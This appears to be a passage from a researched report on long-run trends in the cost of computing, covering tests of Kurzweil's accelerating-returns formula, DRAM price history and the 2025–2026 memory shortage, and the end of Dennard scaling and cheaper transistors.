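On the floating-point speed test, the cost of computing rose by 15 percent a year after 2015. But scores on this test kept rising by about 14 percent a year in the much larger sample that Coyle and Hampton used to measure performance without prices. If the two samples are comparable, the price of the processors tested must have risen by about 30 percent a year.

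Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work, and that shortages during the pandemic may have contributed. Most of the rise came before the pandemic, which counts against the shortages as an explanation. When they moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, the cost on this test rose by 23 percent a year from 2013 to 2017 and fell slightly afterwards.

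The way they priced machines with several processors may also have contributed to this result. They multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they say probably overstates the cost, and a second chip speeds up a single task much less than it raises throughput. If manufacturers submitted servers with more and larger processors over time, the cost of single-task speed would rise even if chip prices stayed the same. SPEC's sample consists mostly of high-end servers, so the result is weak evidence about home computers.

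Without this test, average growth in price-performance after 2015 would be about 9 percent a year instead of 3. The choice of breaks matters as much. With the alternative dates, the average cost of processor computing rose by about 5 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, though the margin of error includes zero, and price-performance then grew by 16 percent a year until 2022. GPUs improved by 15 percent a year over those last five years. The 3 percent average therefore doesn't describe any actual year well, and most of the wide gap between processors and GPUs after 2015 comes from the years 2015 to 2017.

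### Is progress faster than exponential?

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart and saw a line that curved upward instead of a straight one. The doubling time itself was shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of technology, fitted this formula:

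log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here *S* is calculations per second per $1,000 in constant dollars. The right-hand side is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000. The trend is a double exponential because the logarithm of *S*, apart from a constant, itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil explains the curve by feedback, most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount spent on computing. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *c*₁*W*. Knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing in use, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

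d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*N* × *W*

If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If spending grows exponentially, the percentage rate does too, which produces the double exponential. This conclusion assumes that a tenfold increase in computing speeds up the growth of knowledge tenfold. Kurzweil does not test this assumption separately from the curve it is meant to explain.

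He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced separate transistors, so the long trend continues. On this view, a doubling time measured over ten or twenty years describes only the current technology and is too pessimistic a guide to the next.

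Nagy and colleagues statistically tested the shape of the trend on six measures of storage, communication and computing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They used a family of curves in which the doubling time changes by a fixed amount each year. A change of zero gives a plain exponential. The doubling time shrank in all six cases, and they could reject the plain exponential. A curve whose doubling time shrinks this way reaches infinite performance on a definite date, which is impossible, so it must stop fitting the data at some point.

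Nagy and colleagues then compared this curve with two alternatives, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They used a score that penalizes extra parameters. The pair with a break scored better than the original curve on five of the six measures, while the double exponential scored worse on four. The differences were too small to choose between the curves, which lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely afterwards. The researchers also warn that a model with one break gives no reason to rule out another.

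Another reason their data can't settle the matter is that they come from a collection published in 2006, so they stop at about the time processors slowed down. The next table compares Kurzweil's formula with measurements that continue to 2022.

| Period | Devices | Measured doubling time (years) | Formula's doubling time at mid-period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | All | more than 100 | 3.1 |
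| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | Processors | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Processors | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |

From 1945 to 2006 the formula fits well on average, giving a doubling every 1.6 years against a measured 1.5. But a straight line would fit about as well over those years. The curve and the line differ most before 1945 and after 2005, and in both periods the measurements are far from the curve.

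The formula's starting point is doubtful for the early period. In 1900 it gives one calculation every 28 hours for a $1,000 machine. Nordhaus lists a typical calculator of that time at about $5,300 in 1996 dollars. Using his figures for its speed and his conversion from manual computing to instructions per second, it provided about 800 times more computing per dollar than the formula implies. From that higher starting point, progress up to 1940 was much slower than a doubling every three years. This supports a sudden change in the 1940s rather than a smooth acceleration. *transcending moores law* argues that the Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend, but the largest change in Nordhaus's series falls in the middle of the Second World War.

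Supporters of the curve also argue that anyone who extrapolated the latest exponential trend at any time in the past century would have been too pessimistic. The table supports this only at the 1945 and 1985 breaks. Growth sped up after both, so forecasters who projected the previous decade's rate would have guessed too low. At every other break, growth slowed or stayed about the same, and the same method would have guessed too high.

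Part of the quarrel is over what "exponential" means. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which Rieber wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, describes an exchange between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who denied that computing had followed an exponential trend. Kurzweil replied that, if so, the quarter-MIPS computer costing several million dollars that he used in 1967 and the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000 could never have existed. Tuomi meant that growth had not kept to a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil's two machines show an enormous total improvement, but that could have happened without a constant rate.

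### Testing the forecasts

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and his formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for that year. AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card released in 2023 for $270, does 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is about 1/135 of the formula's value.

This comparison is harsh on Kurzweil, who assumed simple neural-network calculations that would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The nearest equivalent is arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at $1,600, can do about 660 trillion such operations a second, or 4.1 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. This falls short of his formula by a factor of 26, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce the gap by less than half. The formula was about four years early for 8-bit arithmetic and seven years early for 32-bit.

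Nordhaus made a better forecast in 2002 by extrapolating steady growth of 80 percent a year. He expected a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to cost around $2,000 by 2025. In 2023, $2,000 already bought about 8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second at the RTX 4090's ratio of speed to price. For 32-bit numbers, at the RX 7600's ratio, it bought about a sixth of the forecast speed. His forecast was somewhat optimistic for conventional arithmetic because growth fell well below 80 percent a year soon after he made it.

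In 2023, supporters of the upward curve extended it to 2030 and expected computing per dollar to improve roughly 1,000-fold in those seven years, compared with about 10-fold on a plain exponential. Critics objected that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that each operation needs a minimum amount of energy. The supporters replied that prices also depend on manufacturing costs and volume, so computing can get cheaper even if chips hardly improve. This is a fair point about price, but it doesn't account for a factor of 1,000. Kurzweil's own formula gives a factor of about 260 for the same period.

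The first results are much closer to the plain exponential than to Kurzweil's formula. At Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year for AI chips, computing per dollar grew by a factor of 2.2 between 2023 and 2025. Steady growth to 10-fold by 2030 required a factor of 1.9 by 2025, while Kurzweil's formula gave 4.7 and steady growth to 1,000-fold required 7.2. If growth continues at 49 percent a year, the total by 2030 will be about 16. Reaching 1,000 would now take a further 450-fold increase in five years. Computing per dollar would have to more than triple every year, compared with roughly doubling every year in Nordhaus's fastest decade.

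## Measuring the price of memory separately

The same computer can sell at very different prices depending on how much memory it has. *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products* (Upton, 2026) gives a price of $385 for the Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The 1 GB version costs $45 and has the same processor, so it does 8.6 times as many additions per dollar. A series that follows only the price of arithmetic would make the 16 GB version look like a bad bargain, even though a buyer whose program needs 10 GB can't use the 1 GB version.

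Memory is also a separate industry. Processor designers aim for speed, while memory makers try to fit as many bits as possible on a piece of silicon and charge by the bit. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply in their own plants, and large customers negotiate contract prices with them every quarter. The price of memory can therefore rise while the price of arithmetic falls, as happened in 2025 and 2026.

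### From delay lines to DRAM

The Elliott 405 kept the numbers it was working on as sound pulses in nickel wires, and most other data on a magnetic drum or film. The IBM 704 used magnetic cores, which an electric current could magnetise in one direction or the other. Core memory cost about 20 cents a bit in 1960. At that price, the 16 GB in a Raspberry Pi 5 would have cost $27 billion. By 1974 core memory cost about 1 cent a bit, a fall of 19 percent a year, and chips holding 4,096 bits had come to cost the same per bit.

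Those chips were an early form of DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory. DRAM stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the wiring. The charge leaks away, so the circuits must read and rewrite every bit many times a second. The word "dynamic" refers to this refreshing.

### McCallum's price series

John C. McCallum, the retired computer science professor whose list of machines Nordhaus used, also collected memory prices going back to 1957. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a website that continues his series to 2026, describes each entry as the lowest listed retail price, not adjusted for inflation. The entries are not averages or contract prices, and they don't show that anyone bought memory at those prices. Large computer makers may pay much more or less.

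Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) converts the series to constant 2020 dollars per terabyte. It covers 1957 to 2023, so it misses the recent price rise. Only five of the sixteen years before 1973 have data, so the early part of the line is approximate.

Some charts of McCallum's data could not show a price rise even if they were up to date. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) plots the lowest price recorded up to each year, so the line can only fall or stay level. The title is also wrong, because the chart shows the price of memory and storage, and halved efficiency would mean computers got worse.

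AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* fits trends to McCallum's prices and to a second series from Objective Analysis, a market research firm, after adjusting both for inflation.

| Series | Yearly fall, whole period | Halving time (years) | Yearly fall since 2010 | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, 1957–2018 | 36% | 1.5 | 15% | 4.3 |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | 33% | 1.7 | 12% | 5.4 |

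A fall of 36 percent a year compounds to a factor of more than 600 billion over 61 years. The agreement between the two series is weaker support because they may not be independent. AI Impacts could not find out where Objective Analysis got its prices and suspects that some of them may come from McCallum.

The slowdown after 2010 appears in both series. If the price had kept falling by 36 percent a year from 2010 to 2018, instead of 15 percent, memory would have been almost ten times cheaper in 2018. Estimating recent memory prices from the average rate of decline since 1957 therefore gives an error of about that size, even before accounting for the current shortage.

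Prices also swing widely around the trend. A memory plant takes years to build and costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. When prices are high, several makers expand at once, and their new plants open together and flood the market. Moore's example of an 80 percent drop within a year came from one such glut. The swings continued in the following decades. Server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, and average DRAM prices later fell to between 20 and 30 cents. Measuring from a peak to a low point therefore exaggerates progress, while the reverse can hide it completely.

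### Which of the 405's stores to compare with DRAM

The delay lines are a fairer comparison for DRAM than the drum, which worked more like a disk. Like DRAM, the delay lines lost their contents unless the machine kept regenerating them.

The choice between the drum and the delay lines changes the result by a factor of 12.8, because the drum held 16,384 bytes and a basic set of delay lines held 1,280. The next table shows how many times more memory per dollar three Raspberry Pi boards offered than an average-priced 405.

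| Board and price | Compared with the delay lines | Compared with the drum |
|---|---|---|
| Pi Zero, 2015, $5 | 20 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 16 GB Pi 5, January 2025, $120 | 27 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 16 GB Pi 5, November 2026, $385 | 8.3 billion | 650 million |

Counting the drum as memory reduces the factor more than the price rise of 2025 and 2026 did, since the Pi 5 became only 3.2 times as expensive. But because of that rise, a dollar spent on the 16 GB board in November 2026 bought 43 megabytes, less than the 102 megabytes it bought with a Pi Zero in 2015.

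All six factors use the price of a whole machine divided by its memory. Memory accounts for most of the price of the 16 GB Pi 5, but most of the 405's price went on other equipment, so the table exaggerates how far the price of memory itself has fallen. McCallum's series avoids this problem for most of its length by using the prices of memory products.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, forecasters still expected memory to get cheaper. The Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%* reported a forecast that server memory prices would fall by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2025. By October 2026, according to a research director at the market research firm Counterpoint, DRAM that had once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit cost about $2. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that is a rise from around $2 to $16 per gigabyte.

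TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue rose 369 percent from a year earlier to just under $200 billion, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4 percent. The average price was $1.90 per gigabit.

These figures also show that the price took more than a year to rise from 20 or 30 cents to $2. If revenue grew 4.69-fold and shipments 1.04-fold, the average price rose about 4.5-fold, from roughly 42 cents, so by the third quarter of 2025 it must already have been well above its low point. Counterpoint's analyst said that shipments rose 4 percent "in the quarter", which may mean since the previous quarter. If so, shipments probably grew more over the full year, and the price rose somewhat less than 4.5-fold.

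Figures from a second firm, the Taiwanese market research company TrendForce, confirm the size of the increase. In *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), TrendForce put global DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $41.4 billion. A year later its figure was more than $192 billion, a rise of about 365 percent, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The table adds the quarters in between, with Counterpoint's figure for early 2026 and TrendForce's for the others.

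| Quarter | DRAM revenue (billion dollars) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 41.4 | +31% |
| October–December 2025 | 53.6 | +29% |
| January–March 2026 | 97 | +81% |
| April–June 2026 | 154.7 | +60% |
| July–September 2026 | 192.6 | +24% |

Memory prices rose fastest at the start of 2026 and have kept rising since, but more slowly. In early December, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, or 15 to 20 percent with AI memory included. Long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the volume, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

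Prices per gigabit vary widely between products. TechRadar gives the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard for PCs and servers, as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The September price works out to $3 per gigabit, well above the average of $1.90. An 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type cost $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 per gigabit. DDR4 was more expensive per bit probably because makers had been moving production to DDR5 since at least 2024.

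If 25 cents was the normal price, $1.90 is 7.6 times as high. AI Impacts found that memory prices fell 15 percent a year after 2010, and at that rate they take more than twelve years to fall by the same factor.

### Why a small shortage multiplied the price

AI companies' demand for memory grew faster than makers could expand production. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. HBM can deliver data much faster than ordinary memory, but it is harder to make. James (2026) reports in *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price* that HBM takes about three times as many wafers (the silicon discs on which makers form chips) as ordinary memory.

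Switching production from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces the total supply of bits because each wafer yields fewer. If a maker moves 15 percent of its wafers to HBM and each then yields a third as many bits, those wafers supply 5 percent of the old output instead of 15, and total output falls by 10 percent. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) described makers moving their most advanced production and new capacity to HBM and server memory, leaving less for other buyers.

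HBM is only part of the explanation, because its share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026 as revenue from ordinary memory grew even faster. Counterpoint attributes the growth in ordinary memory to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software and so need many ordinary processors with their own memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes servers moving from one ordinary processor for every four GPUs toward one for every GPU. It also estimates that HBM sold for about the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM but cost roughly three times as much to make, so makers now had a reason to favour ordinary memory too.

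TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimated in July 2026 that supply fell short of demand by only 1 to 2 percent that year. Such a small gap can multiply the price when makers can't quickly produce more and the largest buyers would rather pay than leave a data centre unfinished, because the price then rises until other buyers give up. Worldwide PC shipments fell 20 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, and smartphone shipments also fell 20 percent.

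High memory prices may force even the largest buyers to cut other spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, these forecasts leave 105 for everything except memory and storage in 2026, and 95 in 2027. Spending on processors, buildings and power equipment together would therefore fall by about 9 percent in 2027, even as total spending grew by half. The 2027 share depends on prices staying high, but the forecasts show that expensive memory can limit how much processing power a company buys.

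### What happened to the Raspberry Pi

Raspberry Pi sells the same board with different amounts of memory, so its price list shows the effect of the shortage unusually clearly. TechRadar's *Raspberry Pi 5 price hike* lists the successive prices of the 16 GB Pi 5.

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | $120 |
| December 2025 | $145 |
| February 2026 | $205 |
| April 2026 | $305 |
| November 2026 | $385 |

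The total increase of $265 works out to $16.60 per gigabyte on the board. Counterpoint's average prices imply that memory rose by about $13 to $14 per gigabyte, which can account for most of the increase. Upton also blamed shortages of other components and a lack of alternative suppliers of 16 GB parts.

Prices rose much less for boards with less memory. Upton (2026) announced in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* that the 2 GB Pi 5 would rise by $12.50 to $77.50, while the price of the 1 GB version would not change. The 8 GB version costs $175, and the 16 GB version costs $210 more than that, which exceeds the price of a second 8 GB board.

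The Pi Zero escaped the price rises for a different reason. It uses an older type of memory, LPDDR2, and Raspberry Pi's *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) explains that the company held several years' stock of it. In April 2026, when the newer LPDDR4 memory had become seven times as expensive within a year, Raspberry Pi still expected no change to the Zero's price. Because that price reflects what the company paid for memory before the shortage, a comparison between the Elliott 405 and a Pi Zero bought in 2026 would not show the shortage's effect.

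Retail prices can also diverge from memory prices because of a company's pricing decisions. In November, Raspberry Pi raised the price of its 16 GB board but not that of the 500+, a computer built into a keyboard. The 500+ then cost $25 more than the bare board and had the same processor and memory, plus a keyboard and 256 GB of storage.

### When supply may ease

SK hynix predicts that the memory shortage will last through 2030. Micron's chief executive said in November 2026 that the shortage would be worse in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that the company had already sold 75 percent of its 2027 supply (Thomas, *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028*).

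TrendForce expects prices to ease sooner. On 18 November it forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second and at most 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Nine days later it changed its forecast for the second half of 2027 to roughly flat prices and predicted that they would fall from early 2028. Combined with the rise expected at the end of 2026, the revised forecast would still leave prices 19 to 37 percent above their third-quarter 2026 level by the end of 2027.

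In TrendForce's more pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* gives four reasons: consumers are buying fewer devices, Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders, tighter export controls could cut demand for AI servers, and the new plants should be producing by 2028.

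*Trendforce*, an article in the Swiss retailer Digitec's magazine, points out that part of the disagreement comes from timing and scope. The makers gave their main forecasts in September and October, before the signs of weaker demand, and included HBM, while TrendForce was forecasting contract prices for ordinary DRAM. The forecasts for 2028 still conflict, and Micron's chief executive repeated his view in November. The makers also gain from the belief that memory will remain scarce, because it strengthens their position in price negotiations.

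TrendForce has no such interest, but it repeatedly underestimated this price rise. *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for the last quarter of 2025 from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the following quarter from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent after only a month. TrendForce's date for the turn is plausible because it matches the opening of new plants, but the forecast changed within nine days in November and could easily change again.

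Memory could remain expensive even if its price falls in 2028. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports a forecast by the brokerage GF Securities of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and $8 in 2028. The 2028 price equals $1 per gigabit, still at least three times the price before the shortage. Even the largest fall GF Securities considers, 75 percent from the 2027 price, would leave memory at 50 cents per gigabit.

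### A cycle or a break in the trend

Profit margins suggest that most of the price rise is cyclical. Micron reported a gross margin of 86.8 percent, so production costs were only 13.2 percent of its revenue. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, that would be about 25 cents, close to the price of memory before the shortage. The estimate is rough, because Micron's margin also covers flash memory and the average price is for the whole industry. But the margin could not be so high if production had become several times more expensive. Makers could cut prices by far more than half and still make money, and such high margins give them a strong reason to add capacity.

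The height of the 2026 peak is harder to explain as part of an ordinary cycle. If memory had become 15 percent cheaper each year after the 2018 peak of $1, a similar peak in 2026 would have been about 27 cents. The actual price is seven times that. The 2018 price is for server modules and the 2026 price is an average of all DRAM, so the two are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a factor of seven.

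Contracts may also keep prices from falling as far as they used to. Micron has signed 26 multiyear agreements, which it expects to cover more than 35 percent of its revenue through 2030. Customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, and many of the agreements set a minimum price. TechInsights expects the industry's profit margins to settle above those of earlier cycles. But the Harvard Business School professor Willy Shih, whom TechRadar quotes from Fortune, notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived.

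Higher margins alone would not end the long decline. If makers earned twice as much per bit as before, the price would be higher but could keep falling at its old rate. A lasting break in the trend would require production costs per bit to stop falling. The slowdown after 2010 lasted through a full rise and fall in prices, so it is better evidence of that kind of change than the shortage is.

The first useful test will come when the new plants have been running for about a year, perhaps in 2029. If 25 cents per gigabit was the normal price in early 2025 and prices kept falling at the slower rate seen since 2010, memory would then cost about 13 cents per gigabit in constant dollars. A price near that level would mean the shortage was cyclical. If the price settled at 50 cents while production costs kept falling, the makers would have gained lasting power over prices. If it stayed high with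 ordinary profit margins, memory would have become more expensive to make than the earlier trend implied.

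## Finding out why computing became cheaper

Once the shortage ends, memory makers can cut prices only as far as their production costs allow, and in the long run the same is true of processors. Anyone who extends a price trend therefore assumes that whatever lowered production costs will keep lowering them. From the early 1960s to about 2004, computing became cheaper mainly because chipmakers fitted more transistors on a piece of silicon that cost little more than before, and because the smaller transistors ran faster without making the chip hotter. The first cause has weakened and the second has ended. Designers have found other ways to speed up chips, but several of these can be used only once.

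### Moore's cost curve

A bigger chip spreads the fixed cost of packaging and testing over more components, but it is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Moore's cheapest number of components per chip is the number that balances these two effects.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A wafer costs $6,000 and has 60,000 square millimetres of usable area, so silicon costs 10 cents per square millimetre, which holds 100 million transistors. Packaging and testing add $10 for each good chip. Fatal defects fall at random, on average one per 1,000 square millimetres, so the share of good chips, called the yield, is e^(−*A*/1000) for a chip of area *A*. A good chip then costs:

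Cost = 0.10 × *A* / e^(−*A*/1000) + 10

| Area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Yield | Silicon per good chip | With packaging | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 95% | $5.26 | $15.26 | $3.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | $11.05 | $21.05 | $2.11 |
| 300 | 30 | 74% | $40.50 | $50.50 | $1.68 |
| 800 | 80 | 45% | $178.04 | $188.04 | $2.35 |

The exact minimum is at 276 square millimetres, though the curve is so flat there that 300 costs practically the same.

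If cleaner manufacturing halves the number of defects, the lowest cost falls by 12 percent, to $1.47 per billion transistors, and the chip size that achieves it grows to 404 square millimetres. Smaller transistors can save much more. If twice as many fit on each square millimetre and the wafer still costs $6,000, the cost halves to $0.84. But if the denser wafer costs $12,000, the cost falls only to $1.47, because the maker saves on packaging and scrap but not on silicon. Most of the benefit of shrinking transistors therefore depends on the wafer price rising more slowly than the density.

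Early chips were far to the left on this curve. Moore said in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that the cheapest circuit in 1962 had about ten components, and that yields collapsed beyond that number. In 1965 he wrote that makers had no incentive to improve yields, because packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside. He saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100 percent.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

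In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when a designer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor, *κ*. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, and Dennard's rules give the increase in speed. A typical generation had a *κ* of about 1.4.

| Quantity | Change | With *κ* = 1.4 |
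|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness of insulation | 1/*κ* | 0.7 |
| Voltage *V* | 1/*κ* | 0.7 |
| Current *I* | 1/*κ* | 0.7 |
| Capacitance *C* | 1/*κ* | 0.7 |
| Delay, *CV*/*I* | 1/*κ* | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor, *VI* | 1/*κ*² | 0.5 |
| Transistors per unit area | *κ*² | 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

A transistor's delay is the time its current needs to charge the next transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it. This delay falls by 30 percent, so the clock can run 40 percent faster. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, but each uses half the power, so the chip gets no hotter. It can do about 2.8 times as much switching per second. If its silicon costs the same, each switching operation costs 64 percent less, compared with 50 percent less without the faster clock.

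The rules failed because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and the threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature this leakage can rise as much as tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold is lowered. That figure comes from the heat energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. At first, leakage was so small that designers could accept several tenfold increases. By the early 2000s it was a substantial part of a chip's power, and the insulation under the gate had become so thin that electrons passed through it as well.

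With the voltage fixed, the energy of each switch (proportional to *CV*²) falls by a factor of only 1.4 per generation instead of 2.7. If designers still double the number of transistors and raise the clock speed by 40 percent, the heat per unit area doubles. Even at an unchanged clock speed it rises by 40 percent, so some of the new transistors have to run slowly or stay idle. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. In their data, processor performance still rose roughly a hundredfold between 2000 and the early 2020s, but in every period it grew more slowly than a doubling every two years.

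### What replaced faster clocks

Designers first used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only with work that can proceed in parallel. If a share *s* of a program must run in sequence, *n* cores speed it up by a factor of:

Speed-up = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*]

Under Amdahl's law, if 5 percent of the work must be done in sequence, eight cores are 5.9 times as fast as one and 64 cores are 15 times as fast, but no number of cores can be 20 times as fast. Graphics and neural networks have very little sequential work, so GPUs can use thousands of small arithmetic units. Even for them, switching from one core to many was a one-time gain. After that, the number of cores per dollar can grow only as fast as transistors get cheaper, and heat limits how many can work at once.

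Specialised chips reduce overhead. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy and area to fetch instructions, predict which will come next and move data. A chip for neural networks can start hundreds of multiplications with a single instruction, which spreads the overhead over all of them. The reasoning is the same as in Moore's packaging argument, and so is the limit. Once the overhead per multiplication is small, there is little left to save.

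Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry. To multiply two *n*-bit numbers, a circuit has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with *n*². Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the multiplier about sixteen times smaller. Going from 8 to 4 can shrink it by another factor of four, but the reductions can't continue much further because so few bits remain. Shorter numbers also don't help buyers who need accurate results, as most engineers simulating an aircraft wing do.

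The speed at which a single Nvidia GPU runs neural networks rose a thousandfold in ten years, and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated in a 2023 talk how much each improvement had contributed. Shorter numbers accounted for a factor of 16, more complex instructions for 12.5, and skipping multiplications by zero for 2. Better manufacturing accounted for only 2.5, which is a doubling every seven and a half years. The gains per dollar were smaller, because the later chips were much more expensive. Dally's breakdown is also a reason not to extend the trend, since getting another factor of 16 from shorter numbers would mean computing with two-bit numbers.

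Advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one, is the newest of these methods. *TSMC shows smaller, faster chips without a pricey new tool from ASML*, a Reuters story in The Standard from April 2026, describes the plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and Google. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory in a package. TSMC expects to be able to join ten large chips and twenty stacks by 2028. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that Moore's law was "morphing" from one chip in a package to many.

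That may be fair for components per package, but the buyer of a package with five times as many chips also pays for five times as much silicon. Packaging lowers the price of computing mainly by reducing the silicon that is scrapped. In the invented example, the silicon for one good 800-square-millimetre chip costs $178, while the silicon for eight good 100-square-millimetre chips costs $88, because a defect ruins only one small chip. Joining the eight saves money if it costs less than $90. Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts.

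Designers can also use the most expensive process only for the parts that need it. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang describes a 2 nm computing chip packaged with slower parts made at 3, 4 or 5 nm. Both savings are limited, though. The yield in the example is already 90 percent at 100 square millimetres, so making the chips smaller gains little. Large packages also bend and crack as they heat up, because their materials expand at different rates. An analyst told Reuters that this had been a problem for Nvidia's Rubin.

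### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

The remaining cause, and the oldest, is cheaper transistors. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each new generation of manufacturing in the early decades doubled transistor density, and the cost per transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. The industry calls a generation a node and names it after a length in nanometres (nm), though the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago.

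In a 2014 article on Design & Reuse, an industry website, Or-Bach, who runs MonolithIC 3D, a company developing an alternative to shrinking transistors, claimed that 28 nm would be the last node to make them cheaper. Or-Bach later reported support from Milind Shah of Google, who told a 2023 conference that the usual 30 percent cut in transistor cost per node "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

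Chipmakers and their suppliers disputed this. When Intel presented its 10 nm process, Intel executive Stacy Smith said the company's cost per transistor was falling slightly faster than it had historically, according to HotHardware's *Intel Details Cannonlake's Advanced 10nm FinFET Node*. Intel then brought that process into volume production years late, so the statement is hard to rely on. ASML's *Moore's Law* also describes lower costs with each generation, but ASML sells the machines that print the patterns on chips.

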